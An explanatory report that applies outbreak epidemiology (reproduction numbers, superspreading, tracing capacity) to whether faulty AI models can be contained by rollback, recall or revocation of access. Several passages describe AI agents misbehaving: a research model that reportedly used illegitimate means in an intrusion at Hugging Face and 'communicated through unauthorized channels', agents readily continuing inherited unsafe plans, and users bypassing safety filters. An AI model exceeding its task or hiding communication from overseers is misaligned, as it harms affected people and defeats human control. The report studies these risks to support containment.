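# Can a faulty AI model still be contained early? Outbreak thresholds applied to rollback, recall and revocation of access

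## What does it mean to contain an outbreak, or a faulty AI model?

Containing a disease outbreak means ending it while it is still small, by finding infected people and keeping them away from others. Epidemiologists can often tell when an outbreak has grown too large for this. Developers of AI models face a problem that looks similar. Some faults come to light only after many people are using a model, and the developer then has to repair the model, withdraw it or cut off access before the fault does more damage. Some researchers have begun to describe AI failures in the language of epidemics, but whether the reasoning about early containment also applies depends on what counts as a case, a contact and a cure in software.

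### Cases, contacts and R

Epidemiologists first decide what counts as a *case*, meaning one instance of a disease. The *Epidemiology Glossary* of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defines a *case definition* as a set of standard criteria for deciding who has the disease, with limits on time, place and person. The CDC's *Lesson 6*, a training text on outbreak investigation, puts writing a working case definition before the systematic search for cases. If investigators loosen the criteria halfway through, the case count will rise even if the disease hasn't spread.

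A faulty AI model calls for the same decision. A case can be one person or system that the fault has harmed. It can also be one AI *agent* carrying the fault, an agent being a model that works through a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. A person who received bad advice and an agent that hands bad instructions to other agents need not spread anything in the same way, so a count that mixes them means little. (Epidemiologists have their own use for "agent": the microbe or chemical that causes a disease. In what follows the word always means the software.)

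The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. Overton, Stage and colleagues (2020), in *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, distinguish R0, the value at the start, when nobody has taken measures and the whole population is susceptible, from Rt, the value at a later time t. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Ten cases with an R of 2 lead to 20 new ones, then 40, then 80; with an R of 0.5 they lead to 5, then 2 or 3, then about 1. The *generation interval*, the time between one case being infected and that case infecting the next, determines how long each step takes. Early estimates of R0 for COVID-19 that Overton and colleagues collected ranged from 1.4 to 6.47, so health authorities were least certain of the number early in the outbreak, when they most needed it.

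R is informative only if cases cause other cases. This happens in a *propagated outbreak*, such as measles passing from child to child. In a *common-source outbreak*, people fall ill from the same source, such as a contaminated dish at a wedding, and do not infect each other. Exposure to a common source can be brief, but the CDC notes that it can also last for weeks, so a case count that keeps rising does not prove that a disease is spreading from person to person.

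The classic measures all work on individual cases and the people around them. As HHS, the US health department, explains to the public, isolation separates sick people from those who are not sick, while quarantine restricts people who were exposed and may or may not turn out to be infected. In *contact tracing*, health workers look for the people a known case may have infected (forward tracing) or the source that infected the case (backward tracing), in order to isolate or warn them. Similar measures could apply to software. Disconnecting a faulty agent would be isolation, and pausing every agent that reads from the same shared folder until someone has checked them would be quarantine. Writers on AI do not always keep this distinction. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, uses "quarantine" for isolating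 agents that are already "infected".

### Containment and mitigation

Containment aims to end an outbreak, while mitigation aims only to make it slower or smaller. *Strategies comparison in response to the two waves of COVID-19* uses the terms this way, describing containment in the pandemic as an attempt to stop the virus completely and the United States' approach as mitigation. *Nonpharmaceutical interventions in Turkey and worldwide during COVID-19 pandemic* makes the same distinction using R, with "suppression" pushing R below 1 and mitigation lowering it, but not that far. *Searching for Digital Technologies in Containment and Mitigation Strategies* reports that the World Health Organization also counts measures that merely delay the spread as containment. The stricter sense is more useful here because, under the looser one, almost any measure that slowed the spread would count as successful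 containment.

For a faulty model, containment means that the fault causes no further harm anywhere, and mitigation means that it goes on causing harm, but more slowly or to fewer people. Taking a model off its developer's servers contains the fault if no copies exist elsewhere and nothing the model has produced is still doing damage, whereas capping the number of requests per hour only mitigates it. In *Deployment Corrections*, a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list complete shutdown alongside partial measures such as blocking particular users, filtering the model's output, and forbidding its use where a failure would be dangerous. They expect developers to mix these according to the threat. Containment in this sense does not repair anything, including the harm the fault has already done to people.

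### How a model reaches its users

A developer's remaining options for dealing with a fault depend largely on where the model is. The core of a model is its *weights*, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Weights are not useful to a user until someone runs them on suitable computers and builds software around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, therefore distinguishes the model from the system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

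Most people use a model as a *hosted* service. The weights stay on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and users send messages over a network, through an app or a website. Businesses often connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model and receive answers. A company can use an API to build a product on another company's model, such as a customer-service chatbot, and the people who use the product may never learn whose model it is. The European Union's AI Act calls the company that builds the product a "downstream provider", a term the European Commission's *Article 3* page lists among the Act's definitions. An agent's output takes effect more directly than a chatbot's answer, which a reader may ignore. The agent creates files, acts on websites or delegates work to other agents, often with nobody looking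 at each step.

The developer of a hosted model can change it for every user. With an *open-weight* model, anyone can download the weights and run a copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can roll back all the copies. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can take the files down, which deters casual users, but people who have stored the weights or posted them elsewhere still have them. Other developers who have built the model into their products inherit its flaws, and its maker cannot force them to install a fix. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the risks of such models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released".

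There is also an intermediate case, in which a developer gives the weights to selected partners. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models to which the developer or another upstream party still controls access, and urge developers to take particular care when partners hold the weights.

### Rollback, recall and revocation of access

Suppose a developer releases version 2 of a model, and the new version overlooks decimal commas, so "2,5 mg" in a doctor's note becomes a dose of 25 mg.

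A *rollback* replaces the faulty version, or its faulty settings, with an earlier one. The developer switches its servers back to version 1, and the next note from any clinic goes to a model that reads commas properly. This requires an earlier version without the fault. O'Brien and colleagues also consider a case where nobody is sure the previous versions are free of the fault, so the company withdraws them too.

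A *recall* removes the model from everyone who has it, including copies already handed over. If a hospital group runs version 2 on its own machines, the developer has to persuade or oblige the hospitals to delete or disable it, and the hospitals have to do so. The AI Act, in the European Commission's published text, defines recall similarly, as any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. The Act uses "withdrawal" only for stopping a system in the supply chain from becoming available. Outside the Act, people use "withdrawal" more loosely, for taking a model away from users by any of these means.

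*Revocation of access* ends the ability of some or all users to call a hosted model. In the example, the developer might cut off the one software firm that sells dose calculations to clinics and leave everyone else connected. The decision can also come from outside the company. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, an order discussed in Hengesbaugh's *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide, according to Forrester's *Total Recall*.

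### What counts as a fault

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a malfunction as the failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended, resulting in incorrect or harmful outputs or a disruption. This covers several kinds of event. A model's behaviour may worsen, for example when an update makes it agree with whatever a distressed user believes. A bug in the software around the model may show one customer another customer's conversation, even though the model itself works normally. A safeguard may fail, as in a scenario imagined by O'Brien and colleagues, where a company's filters hold for six months until people use a leaked rival model to write prompts that bypass the filters faster than the company can patch them. An agent may also exceed its task, as in the intrusion at Hugging Face that Wu and colleagues recount. OpenAI attributed that intrusion mainly to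 an internal research model using illegitimate means to solve hard problems.

A fault can appear in a model that nobody has altered. In another hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the hourly limit on prompts after a long period of safe use. The higher limit makes it practical to run agents on the model for long stretches, and some users use these agents for political sabotage and to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers. This rolls back a setting rather than the model's weights. If the danger had come from a new technique that users had worked out, there would have been no earlier setting to restore.

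The AI Act's term "serious incident" sets a higher bar. It means a malfunction or incident that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. That bar is too high for a study of early containment, because a developer that waits for a serious incident will not act until the first severe cases have occurred.

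### The argument for an early window

The case for treating a faulty model like a young outbreak runs as follows.

1. Harm from a faulty model grows with the time that the model is in use.
2. It grows because cases cause further cases.
3. The available measures work only while cases are few.
4. The people responsible can recognise a fault before cases reach that point.
5. So there is an early window in which they can contain the fault, and that window may be closing.

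The sections below test these premises in turn. They are not equally hard to meet, and the first proves little without the second. Suppose that a faulty hosted model harms 1,000 new people a day. After ten days there are 10,000 cases, but if those people do not pass the harm on, switching the model off stops all new cases, whether it happens on day one, day ten or day one hundred. Delay means that many more people are harmed, but it never becomes too late to stop new cases. Suppose instead that there are ten cases and the number doubles every day. After ten days there are again about 10,000, but each is now a separate source of harm that remains after the original model is switched off.

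Wu and colleagues formulate premise 2 explicitly for AI agents. Their unit is the agent session, which is one agent working on one task. A session counts as infected when it follows an unsafe plan and can pass it to others. In the simplest version of their model, R0 is the number of times an infected session hands its work to another session before it recovers or someone stops it, multiplied by the probability that the recipient continues the plan. With five hand-offs, R0 is 0.5 if that probability is one in ten and 2.5 if it is one in two. They offer this as a hypothesis. Their experiments measured single steps of the process, and they did not observe a self-sustaining outbreak.

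Premise 3 assumes a *case-count threshold*, a number of cases beyond which a given set of measures will probably fail. In a comparison of 69 countries, *COVID-19 prevention and control effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions* found that the countries with low morbidity had taken relatively strict measures long before they passed 100 cases. This fits the premise, although countries that act early may well differ from the rest in other ways. Even without contagion, a faulty model could become hard to withdraw. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to pull a model once many products depend on it. Microsoft took down Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down Galactica after three days, before many products could come to depend on them.

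Premise 4 concerns two delays. The *detection delay* runs from the first case until the responsible people recognise the fault, and the *reaction delay* runs from then until the measure takes full effect. If cases cause further cases, the sum of these delays must be short relative to the generation interval, or several rounds of spread will happen before anything stops them. A fault that agents pass on within minutes would leave far less time to respond than one that spreads at the pace of human conversation.

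The claim that the window may be closing needs separate support, because the first four premises could all be true without the window narrowing. One reason it might be closing is the spread of open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so capable models increasingly exist in copies that nobody can recall. Another is the growing use of agents that hand work to one another, because those hand-offs are the contacts through which a fault would have to spread.

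## Why can an outbreak be stopped early but not late?

The argument for an early window depends on its third premise, that the available measures work only while cases are few. For infectious diseases this is only sometimes true, partly because "threshold" has several meanings. It can mean R = 1. If measures hold R below 1, an outbreak ends whether it has ten cases or ten thousand. It can also mean the size above which an outbreak is unlikely to die out by chance. Even when R is above 1, a small outbreak may die out this way, but a large one almost never does. Or it can mean the point at which health workers have more cases than they can handle. The number of cases therefore decides the outcome only when chance or health workers' capacity plays a role.

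### Measures that hold R below 1

Measures that keep R below 1 can stop an outbreak even if they start late, but there will be far more cases and the outbreak will take longer to end. If R stays at 0.5, n cases lead to n × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ...) = 2n cases in all, counting the ones at the start. In general, the total is n/(1 − R). At R = 0.5, ten cases fall to about one in three or four generations, and 10,000 cases take about 13. If the measures only get R down to 0.9, the total is ten times the starting number, and 10,000 cases take nearly 90 generations to fall to about one.

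What matters, then, is whether the measures can push R below 1 at all. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, asked this about isolating people once they show symptoms. They describe a disease by R0 and by θ (theta), the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or from people who never develop any. If isolation prevents a fraction ε of the transmission that would come after symptoms begin, then

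R = R0 × (1 − ε + εθ).

Even with perfect isolation (ε = 1), an average case infects R0 × θ people before anyone can tell that the case is ill. The outbreak can be stopped only if this number is below one, so θ must be below 1/R0.

| Disease | R0 | θ | 1/R0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARS (Hong Kong, 2003) | 2 to 4 | below 11% | 25% to 50% |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 10% to 25% |
| Pandemic influenza | below 21 | 30% to 50% | about 5% at the upper limit |
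| HIV | above 1, up to about 5 | above 80% | 20% at the upper limit |

The first two columns of numbers are estimates by Fraser and colleagues, and the last is calculated from them. SARS meets the condition easily, and they concluded that isolating patients with symptoms was enough to stop it. For smallpox, health workers would also have to trace and quarantine contacts. Influenza would be very hard to control even with 90% effective quarantine and tracing. HIV is not especially transmissible outside high-risk groups, but these measures would have done little against its early spread because people without symptoms caused almost all of it.

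COVID-19 spreads too much before symptoms appear for isolating patients to stop it alone. *Transmission heterogeneities, kinetics, and controllability of SARS-CoV-2* puts R0 at 2.19 and the share of infectiousness before symptoms (θ) at 53%. Multiplying the two gives 1.16 new infections per case before symptoms, so the epidemic would still have grown in a country that isolated every patient as soon as symptoms appeared. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* has a higher estimate of θ, 62%, with an uncertainty range of 50% to 92%. For a faulty AI model, the counterpart of θ would be the share of onward spread that happens before a case is recognizable.

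Fraser and colleagues assumed that isolation follows symptoms immediately. Any delay adds to θ, since patients go on infecting people while they wait. Young, Ruschel and colleagues (2019), in *Consequences of delays and imperfect implementation of isolation in epidemic control*, calculated how much delay is tolerable. In their model health workers isolate a share p of infectious people, τ (tau) days after each becomes infectious. With no delay at all, p has to exceed 1 − 1/R0, which is 60% for an R0 of 2.5. The longest delay that still stops the outbreak is

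D × ln(p / (1 − 1/R0)),

where D is the average infectious period and ln is the natural logarithm. With D at 12 days and R0 at 2.5, health workers have 6.1 days if they isolate everybody and only 3.5 if they isolate 80%.

Grantz, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Maximizing and evaluating the impact of test-trace-isolate programs*, found similar limits for COVID-19 with a different method. Their model divides each generation of infections into detected, quarantined and undetected, and calculates how many new infections each group causes. If every contact of a detected case is quarantined, a programme has to isolate at least 60% of cases at an R of 2.5, 50% at an R of 2 and 34% at an R of 1.5. These thresholds again match 1 − 1/R, give or take rounding. If isolation comes more than 6.4 days after symptoms on average, no programme in the model gets R below 1, however many cases it finds. That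 delay is roughly one generation (6.5 days in the model). If tracers reach only half the contacts, the limit drops to 2.6 days.

*Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* (Juneau, Briand and colleagues, 2023), a review of 32 studies, similarly advises health workers to isolate a patient and quarantine at least 80% of the patient's contacts within two to three days of the first symptoms.

None of these formulas includes the number of cases. In them, a response is too late only if it comes too late in the course of each infection. A programme that isolates people after ten days will fail even with five cases, unless it is lucky. If nearly everyone is isolated within a day, the programme will succeed even with 5,000 cases, provided it can keep up that pace.

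### Small outbreaks can die out by luck

An R above 1 does not guarantee an epidemic, because R is an average and the first case may infect nobody. As *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* notes, an outbreak that starts from one person may die out by chance within a few generations. *Modeling Control Strategies of Respiratory Pathogens* (Pourbohloul, Meyers and colleagues, 2005) used data from Vancouver to simulate a city of 2,000 households, with contacts in homes, workplaces, schools and hospitals. Without intervention, a disease with an R0 of about 1.5 caused a large epidemic with probability 0.50, and one with an R0 of about 5 did so with probability 0.97.

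The chance of dying out can be calculated. Call q the probability that the chain of infections starting from one case eventually ends. Suppose the case infects j people. The chain ends only if all j of the new chains end, and if these are independent, this happens with probability q^j. Averaging over the possible values of j gives

q = p0 + p1·q + p2·q² + p3·q³ + ...,

where pj is the probability that a case infects exactly j people. One solution is always q = 1. If R is above 1 there is also a smaller solution, and that is the true probability. With n separate cases, the outbreak ends by chance only if all n chains do, so the probability is q^n.

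The value of q depends on how unevenly cases infect others. In many diseases most people infect nobody while a few infect a great many, which epidemiologists call *superspreading*. They usually describe it with a negative binomial distribution, which has a mean, R, and a *dispersion parameter*, k. The smaller k is, the more unequal the spread. The equation for q then becomes

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k).

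With R = 1.5 and k = 0.23, a value from a genome-sequencing study of COVID-19, 63% of cases infect nobody and the remaining 37% infect about four people each on average. Solving the equation gives q ≈ 0.86, so the chain of infections from a single imported case has about an 86% chance of dying out without any intervention. If everyone were equally infectious and the number of people each case infected varied only by chance, q would be about 0.42.

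| Cases at the start | R = 1.5, k = 0.23 | R = 1.5, k = 1 | R = 1.1, k = 0.23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86% | 67% | 97% |
| 5 | 48% | 13% | 84% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.03% | 49% |
| 40 | 0.3% | practically 0 | 24% |

The percentages are the chances that the outbreak dies out by itself. They fall steeply as the number of cases grows, so acting early does matter here, but there is no particular number at which the situation changes. Setting a threshold therefore requires choosing an acceptable risk first. At R = 1.5 and k = 0.23, an outbreak with about five cases has an even chance of dying out by itself.

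The last column shows the effect of partial measures. Lowering R from 1.5 to 1.1 leaves it above 1, so a large outbreak will keep growing. With only 20 cases, though, the same reduction raises the chance that the outbreak dies out from 5% to 49%. A measure too weak to end a large epidemic may therefore be well worth taking in the first week.

But if superspreading makes most chains end quickly, the surviving chains have to grow faster than average, because the average over all chains is still 1.5 new cases per case. The estimates of k are also rough. The value of 0.23 comes from *Contact tracing is an imperfect tool for controlling COVID-19 transmission* (Davis, Lucas and colleagues, 2021), which cites other estimates ranging from 0.1 to 0.7.

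The number of cases in the formula also differs from the number on the official list. *Containment, Contact Tracing and Asymptomatic Transmission of Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* (Kinoshita, Anzai and colleagues, 2020) applied this kind of calculation to people with and without symptoms, assuming that 40% of infected people have none. With an R of 2.5 among cases with symptoms, and 75% of those cases traced and isolated, three untraced cases were enough to make a major epidemic more than 97% likely. The probability is this high because, in the paper's equations, three untraced cases with symptoms imply about 20 infections in all, including eight in people without symptoms, whom nobody is looking for.

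Early in the pandemic, Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, simulated outbreaks that began with 5, 20 or 40 cases to see whether isolation and tracing could end them before they reached 5,000 cases. According to Davis and colleagues, the main conclusion was that highly effective tracing would be enough to control an initial outbreak in the United Kingdom. This depended on how much of the transmission came from people without symptoms. The simulations assumed that at most 10% of cases never had symptoms, and that at most 30% of transmission from people who did develop them happened before symptoms appeared. Later estimates were 31% to 42.5% for cases without symptoms and 44% for transmission before symptoms.

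Davis and colleagues extended the same model with the newer estimates, and added tests that miss some infections and people who don't follow the rules. Each simulation began with five undetected cases and an R of 1.1, 1.3 or 1.5, representing transmission under social distancing. They defined a large outbreak as more than 2,000 cases. With good compliance and 80% of contacts traced, tracing lowered R by 6% to 13%, and the largest achievable reduction was about 15%. If few people reported their symptoms or stayed at home, tracing more contacts or tracing them faster had no visible effect.

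A 15% cut lowers an R of 1.5 to about 1.3, and an R of 1.3 to about 1.1. At those two levels, even good tracing leaves the outbreak growing on average and mainly improves the odds that it dies out. Davis and colleagues estimated that with average compliance, 80% of contacts traced and a two-day delay in testing and tracing, the chance of a large outbreak stays below 50% up to a total of 166 cases. With instant testing and tracing, that threshold rises to 357 cases.

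These numbers count all cases so far, observed or not, including many people who will have recovered, so they are much larger than the five in the table above. Tracers in the model reach the same share of contacts however many cases there are, so tracing does not suddenly fail at case 167. The 166 is where the curve crosses 50%, and a government that would accept only a 10% risk would need a lower number.

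### More cases than health workers can handle

In practice, tracers reach a smaller share of contacts when an outbreak gets large, because there are only so many tracers and they have to call people, persuade them and sometimes bring them food. A simple model can show the effect of this limit.

Let each case cause R new cases if nobody intervenes. If tracers deal with a case, they prevent a share e of its onward spread. They can deal with at most C cases per generation. As long as the number of cases, I, is no more than C, the next generation has R(1 − e)I cases. Above C, the tracers deal with C cases and the rest spread freely:

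next generation = R(1 − e)C + R(I − C) = RI − eRC.

The outbreak grows if this is more than I, which happens when I is above

I* = eCR/(R − 1).

With e = 0.8, C = 100 and R = 2, I* is 160. When there are 160 cases, the 100 that tracers handle cause 40 new cases and the other 60 cause 120, so the total stays at 160.

Suppose an outbreak starts with one case and doubles each generation until someone notices it. After seven generations there are 128 cases. If tracers start then, the next three generations have 96, 38 and 15 cases, and the outbreak is nearly over. If they start one generation later, at 256 cases, the next three have 352, 544 and 928. The team, the disease and the effort are the same in both scenarios, so the difference is due entirely to detecting the outbreak one generation later.

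Hiring more tracers adds little time. Doubling C to 200 doubles the threshold to 320, but an outbreak that doubles every generation reaches the new threshold only one generation later. For COVID-19, that would be most of a week. If the cases were AI agents that pass on a fault every ten minutes, and the tracers were engineers checking agents one at a time, doubling the number of engineers would add only ten minutes. Slowing the spread raises the threshold and also gives people more time before the outbreak reaches it. With R at 1.5 instead of 2, the original team could cope with up to 240 cases.

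Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021), in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, found this kind of breakdown in a much more detailed model based on Germany. They divide infected people into a hidden pool, who behave like everyone else, and a traced pool, who isolate themselves. Their model has two tipping points. The first is an R of about 1.9 in the hidden pool, the highest that testing and tracing could compensate for. The second is the capacity of the tracing system. They simulated holidaymakers bringing home 4,000 infections, most of them within a week. Case numbers returned to a stable level when tracers could handle 718 observed cases a day, but the same infections set off an accelerating epidemic when tracers could handle only 470.

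Repeated shocks can also push a country past the tipping point, even if each is manageable alone. In another simulation, about 3,300 infections arrived every six weeks, and the country passed the tipping point with the second wave of arrivals because cases from the first had not yet come down. When the waves were three months apart, this happened with the third.

In the most worrying simulation by Contreras and colleagues, there is no shock. People relax a little, R in the hidden pool goes from 1.8 to 2.0, and cases begin to rise slowly. About 100 days later, new cases exceed the tracers' capacity and the epidemic takes off, although nobody's behaviour has changed at that point. Officials would see a sudden deterioration and would probably look for its cause in recent events, though it lay three months back. The researchers recommend keeping well below the limit because stability is hard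 to restore afterwards.

Treating capacity as a hard limit exaggerates how abrupt the change is. *Contact tracing efficiency, transmission heterogeneity, and accelerating COVID-19 epidemics* (Gardner and Kilpatrick, 2021) models a city of 100,000 people with 15 tracers, who each reach 12 contacts a day. If every case has ten contacts, they can handle 18 new cases a day. With a five-day delay between symptoms and tracing, R is 1.3 while the tracers keep up and approaches 2.2 when they are overwhelmed. R rises gradually between these values, along an S-shaped curve, as the tracers reach a smaller fraction of contacts. Once there are ten times as many contacts as they can reach, tracing has almost no effect.

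Gardner and Kilpatrick also compared two epidemics that both start with an R of 1.35. With practically unlimited tracing, 47% of the population eventually caught the disease. With 15 tracers, 86% did. Normally an epidemic slows down as it runs out of people to infect, but here R rose at first because tracing lost effectiveness faster than the supply of susceptible people shrank. Since R was above 1 from the beginning, there was never a number of cases low enough for tracing to contain, and overload only worsened an outbreak that was already uncontrolled.

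Health agencies have disagreed about what tracers should do once cases pass the limit. In spring 2020 the CDC advised jurisdictions that couldn't investigate most of their new cases to consider suspending or scaling down tracing. Its European counterpart recommended continuing wherever possible, together with physical distancing. Juneau and colleagues point out this conflict and think it may have left tracers unsure which guidance to follow. The simple model partly supports both positions. Above I*, tracing alone will not stop the outbreak, but the 100 cases tracers handle still cause 40 new cases instead of 200. If distancing lowers R at the same time, I* may rise above the current number of cases.

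### Ebola in Nigeria and in West Africa's epidemic

In July 2014 a traveller with Ebola arrived from Liberia in Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities. Hospital staff suspected the disease within days, and health workers followed nearly 900 contacts. Nigeria had 20 cases, eight of them fatal, and was free of Ebola by October. In Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, the virus spread for months before anyone identified it, and the epidemic there grew to more than 28,000 cases.

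The disease was the same, and it was not one of the hardest to contain. Young and colleagues use an R of 1.5 for Guinea and Liberia and 2.5 for Sierra Leone, and their model assumes that infected people can't infect others until the incubation period ends. By their formula, health workers who isolate 80% of patients have 10.5 days to do so in Guinea and Liberia and 3.5 days in Sierra Leone. These targets are demanding but achievable, at least for a few dozen patients. Nigerian health workers followed about 45 contacts for each case. At that rate, 28,000 cases would have meant following well over a million contacts.

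Workload explains only part of the difference. Nigeria dealt with one imported case when its authorities already knew about the epidemic, whereas Guinea's first cases occurred in a remote rural area and nobody was expecting Ebola. Luck may also have helped Nigeria, as it can in any outbreak that begins with a single person. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, a review by 27 researchers, write more generally that an outbreak may be controllable in a place with ample resources and uncontrollable in one without them.

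The West African epidemic did end, however, so an outbreak can sometimes be stopped late. According to Young and colleagues, the response was inadequate until October 2014, when billions of dollars became available for staff, holding centres and treatment units. As health workers became faster at finding patients, they curbed the spread more effectively. In the simple model, C and e rose until the threshold exceeded the number of cases. Once an outbreak passes its case-count threshold, the measures in place at the time can't stop it. Larger measures may still do so, but at much greater expense and after many more deaths.

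### When a case-count threshold exists

Several conditions must hold for an outbreak to have a fixed number of cases beyond which containment fails. One is that, without intervention, each case causes more than one further case on average (R above 1). Otherwise the outbreak ends on its own.

Even when cases are few, the measures can be relied on only if they prevent enough onward spread. In the simple model this means R(1 − e) < 1, or e > 1 − 1/R, the same condition Young and colleagues derive for isolation. If R is 2 and tracers prevent only 40% of onward spread, each case still causes 1.2 new ones, and the outbreak grows from the first case no matter how many tracers there are. A small outbreak might still die out by luck, and it makes sense to improve the odds, but such weak measures can't be relied on however few cases there are.

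The work must also increase with the number of cases, and capacity must lag behind it. Isolation and tracing take more work as cases rise because every case needs a bed, a call or a visit. Thompson and colleagues contrast them with mask-wearing and limits on large gatherings, whose effect depends much less on the size of the outbreak because they apply to everybody, which also tends to make them costly. If capacity could grow as fast as the outbreak, the threshold would keep rising ahead of the number of cases.

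Finally, people have to agree on the goal. Thompson and colleagues list several meanings of "under control": no transmission within an area, R below 1, or few enough severe cases for hospitals to cope with. A limit based on hospital beds can exist even when R is falling, and it is a poor guide to whether the outbreak will end.

For AI models, these conditions separate situations that look alike. A developer who can stop every session of a hosted model with one command needs no more staff for 10,000 sessions than for ten, so that measure has no case-count threshold. A developer who has to ask hospitals one by one to delete their copies does have limited capacity. But if those copies do not cause faults anywhere else, the hospitals not yet contacted are a backlog that does not grow. The developer will eventually clear it, though more patients are harmed the longer that takes. A threshold exists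 only if the copies not yet reached produce new cases faster than the developer can deal with them.

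## Does harm from a faulty model spread from case to case?

A case-count threshold can exist only if cases cause further cases, which is the second premise of the argument for an early window. Many faults don't spread this way. If a model misreads doses for a thousand clinics, each clinic gets the error from the model, not from another clinic. Other faults might spread from case to case, because agents read each other's messages, models train on text that other models wrote, and people copy each other's tricks.

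### Harm from a common source

In the late summer of 1854, cholera killed more than 600 people around Broad Street in London. The physician John Snow traced the deaths to a public water pump, and on September 8 the parish authorities removed its handle. Deaths were already falling by then, partly because many residents had fled, so the removal probably saved fewer lives than is commonly believed. But it would have worked equally well after 60 deaths or 6,000, because people could not catch cholera from a well they no longer drank from.

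Contaminated food works the same way, as long as those who fall ill do not infect others. If a dairy withdraws bad milk, the exposure ends whether 50 or 5,000 people have drunk it. Reported cases may still rise for some days, because the last people to drink it have yet to develop symptoms.

For a fault in a hosted model, the number of cases depends on how much people use the model and for how long:

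cases = users × uses per day × fault rate × (detection delay + reaction delay).

A case here is one harmful use. Suppose 10 million people each use a model five times a day, and one use in 100,000 causes harm. That makes 500 cases a day. Each day the developer takes to notice and fix the fault adds the same 500, so there will be 2,000 cases if it takes four days and 1,000 if it takes two.

The last column below shows how differently a propagated fault behaves. One case appears on day zero, and the number of new cases doubles every day.

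| Days until the fix takes effect | Common source, 500 cases a day | Propagated, doubling daily |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,000 | 7 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 63 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 2,047 |
| 15 | 7,500 | 65,535 |

Cutting the delay from ten days to five halves the harm from the common source, but it prevents 97% of the harm from the propagated fault. The propagated fault is also harder to notice while it is small. If every case led to a complaint and the developer reacted to the hundredth complaint, it would react to the common source within five hours but to the propagated fault only on day six.

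Either kind of fault can produce a steeply rising curve of cases. Developers often release a new version to a few users first. If the version in the example went to 1% of users on the first day, then to 10%, 50% and 100%, it would cause 5, 50, 250 and 500 cases on successive days. Cases would rise as they do in an epidemic, although no case had caused another. To tell the difference, the developer has to divide the number of cases by the number of uses. That ratio stays constant if the cases have a common source and rises if they are contagious.

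Some outbreaks combine a common source with spread from case to case. The Broad Street well became dangerous because waste from a sick baby leaked into it, and the baby's father fell ill on the day the pump handle was removed. Had the pump stayed open, his waste might have contaminated the water again. A faulty model could also start chains of further cases. Suppose it causes 500 cases a day directly. If each case causes 0.5 more on average, the total approaches 1,000 a day and dwindles once the developer fixes the model. If each case causes 1.2 more, the outbreak keeps growing even after the fix. Premise 2 therefore requires R to stay above 1 after the original source is gone.

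### Three routes by which a fault might propagate

| Route | Case | Contact | Recovery | Can R be measured? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents pass instructions or memories to other agents | An agent that has taken on harmful content and can pass it on | Another agent reads its message or file | The agent corrects itself, or someone resets or isolates it | In experiments, yes; in real use, only with records of which agent read what |
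| Model outputs enter training data | A model or text collection with enough machine-written text to lower its quality | A model trains on the collection, or adds its own text to one | Someone filters the collection or retrains the model | So far only from assumed rates |
| Users copy a misuse method | A person who has used the method successfully | Someone else learns of it | The person gives it up, or the method stops working | Roughly, from the growth in recognizable attempts |

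### Agents that pass on instructions

For agents, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, uses much the same formula as Wu and colleagues:

R = k × p,

where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the probability that a reader both follows it and passes it on. An agent that hands its work to a single successor can never push R above 1. On a forum where 1,000 agents read every post, k is 999, and a p of just over 0.1% is enough. The formula assumes that each reader decides independently and that few agents receive the same message twice, so it describes only the beginning of an outbreak.

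Wu and colleagues measured something close to p. They gave four models 20 tasks each, such as handling refunds, releasing software and keeping medical records private. On ordinary versions of the tasks, the models did harm in 0% to 5% of runs. When they had to continue another agent's unfinished work, which included an unsafe plan, they did harm in 40% to 95%. Part of this was due to the models following instructions, since they also did harm in 10% to 90% of runs when someone asked for it directly. Inheriting the plan added 5 to 45 percentage points on top of that.

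So an agent may almost never come up with a harmful plan and still be quite likely to follow one. This is the best reason to think that a rare fault could become a common one. However, R cannot be calculated from these figures, because an agent that carries out a plan does not necessarily pass it on, and Wu and colleagues did not measure how often agents meet or how soon they recover. Each model also attempted each task only once, and a model that does no harm in 20 attempts may still do harm in up to about 14% of attempts in the long run.

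Contacts are also hard to count, because agents may have channels that nobody intended. Wu and colleagues examined 14 setups for testing agents and found that one of them, with its default settings, let two supposedly separate test environments exchange data. OpenAI said that its models "communicated through unauthorized channels" in the Hugging Face incident.

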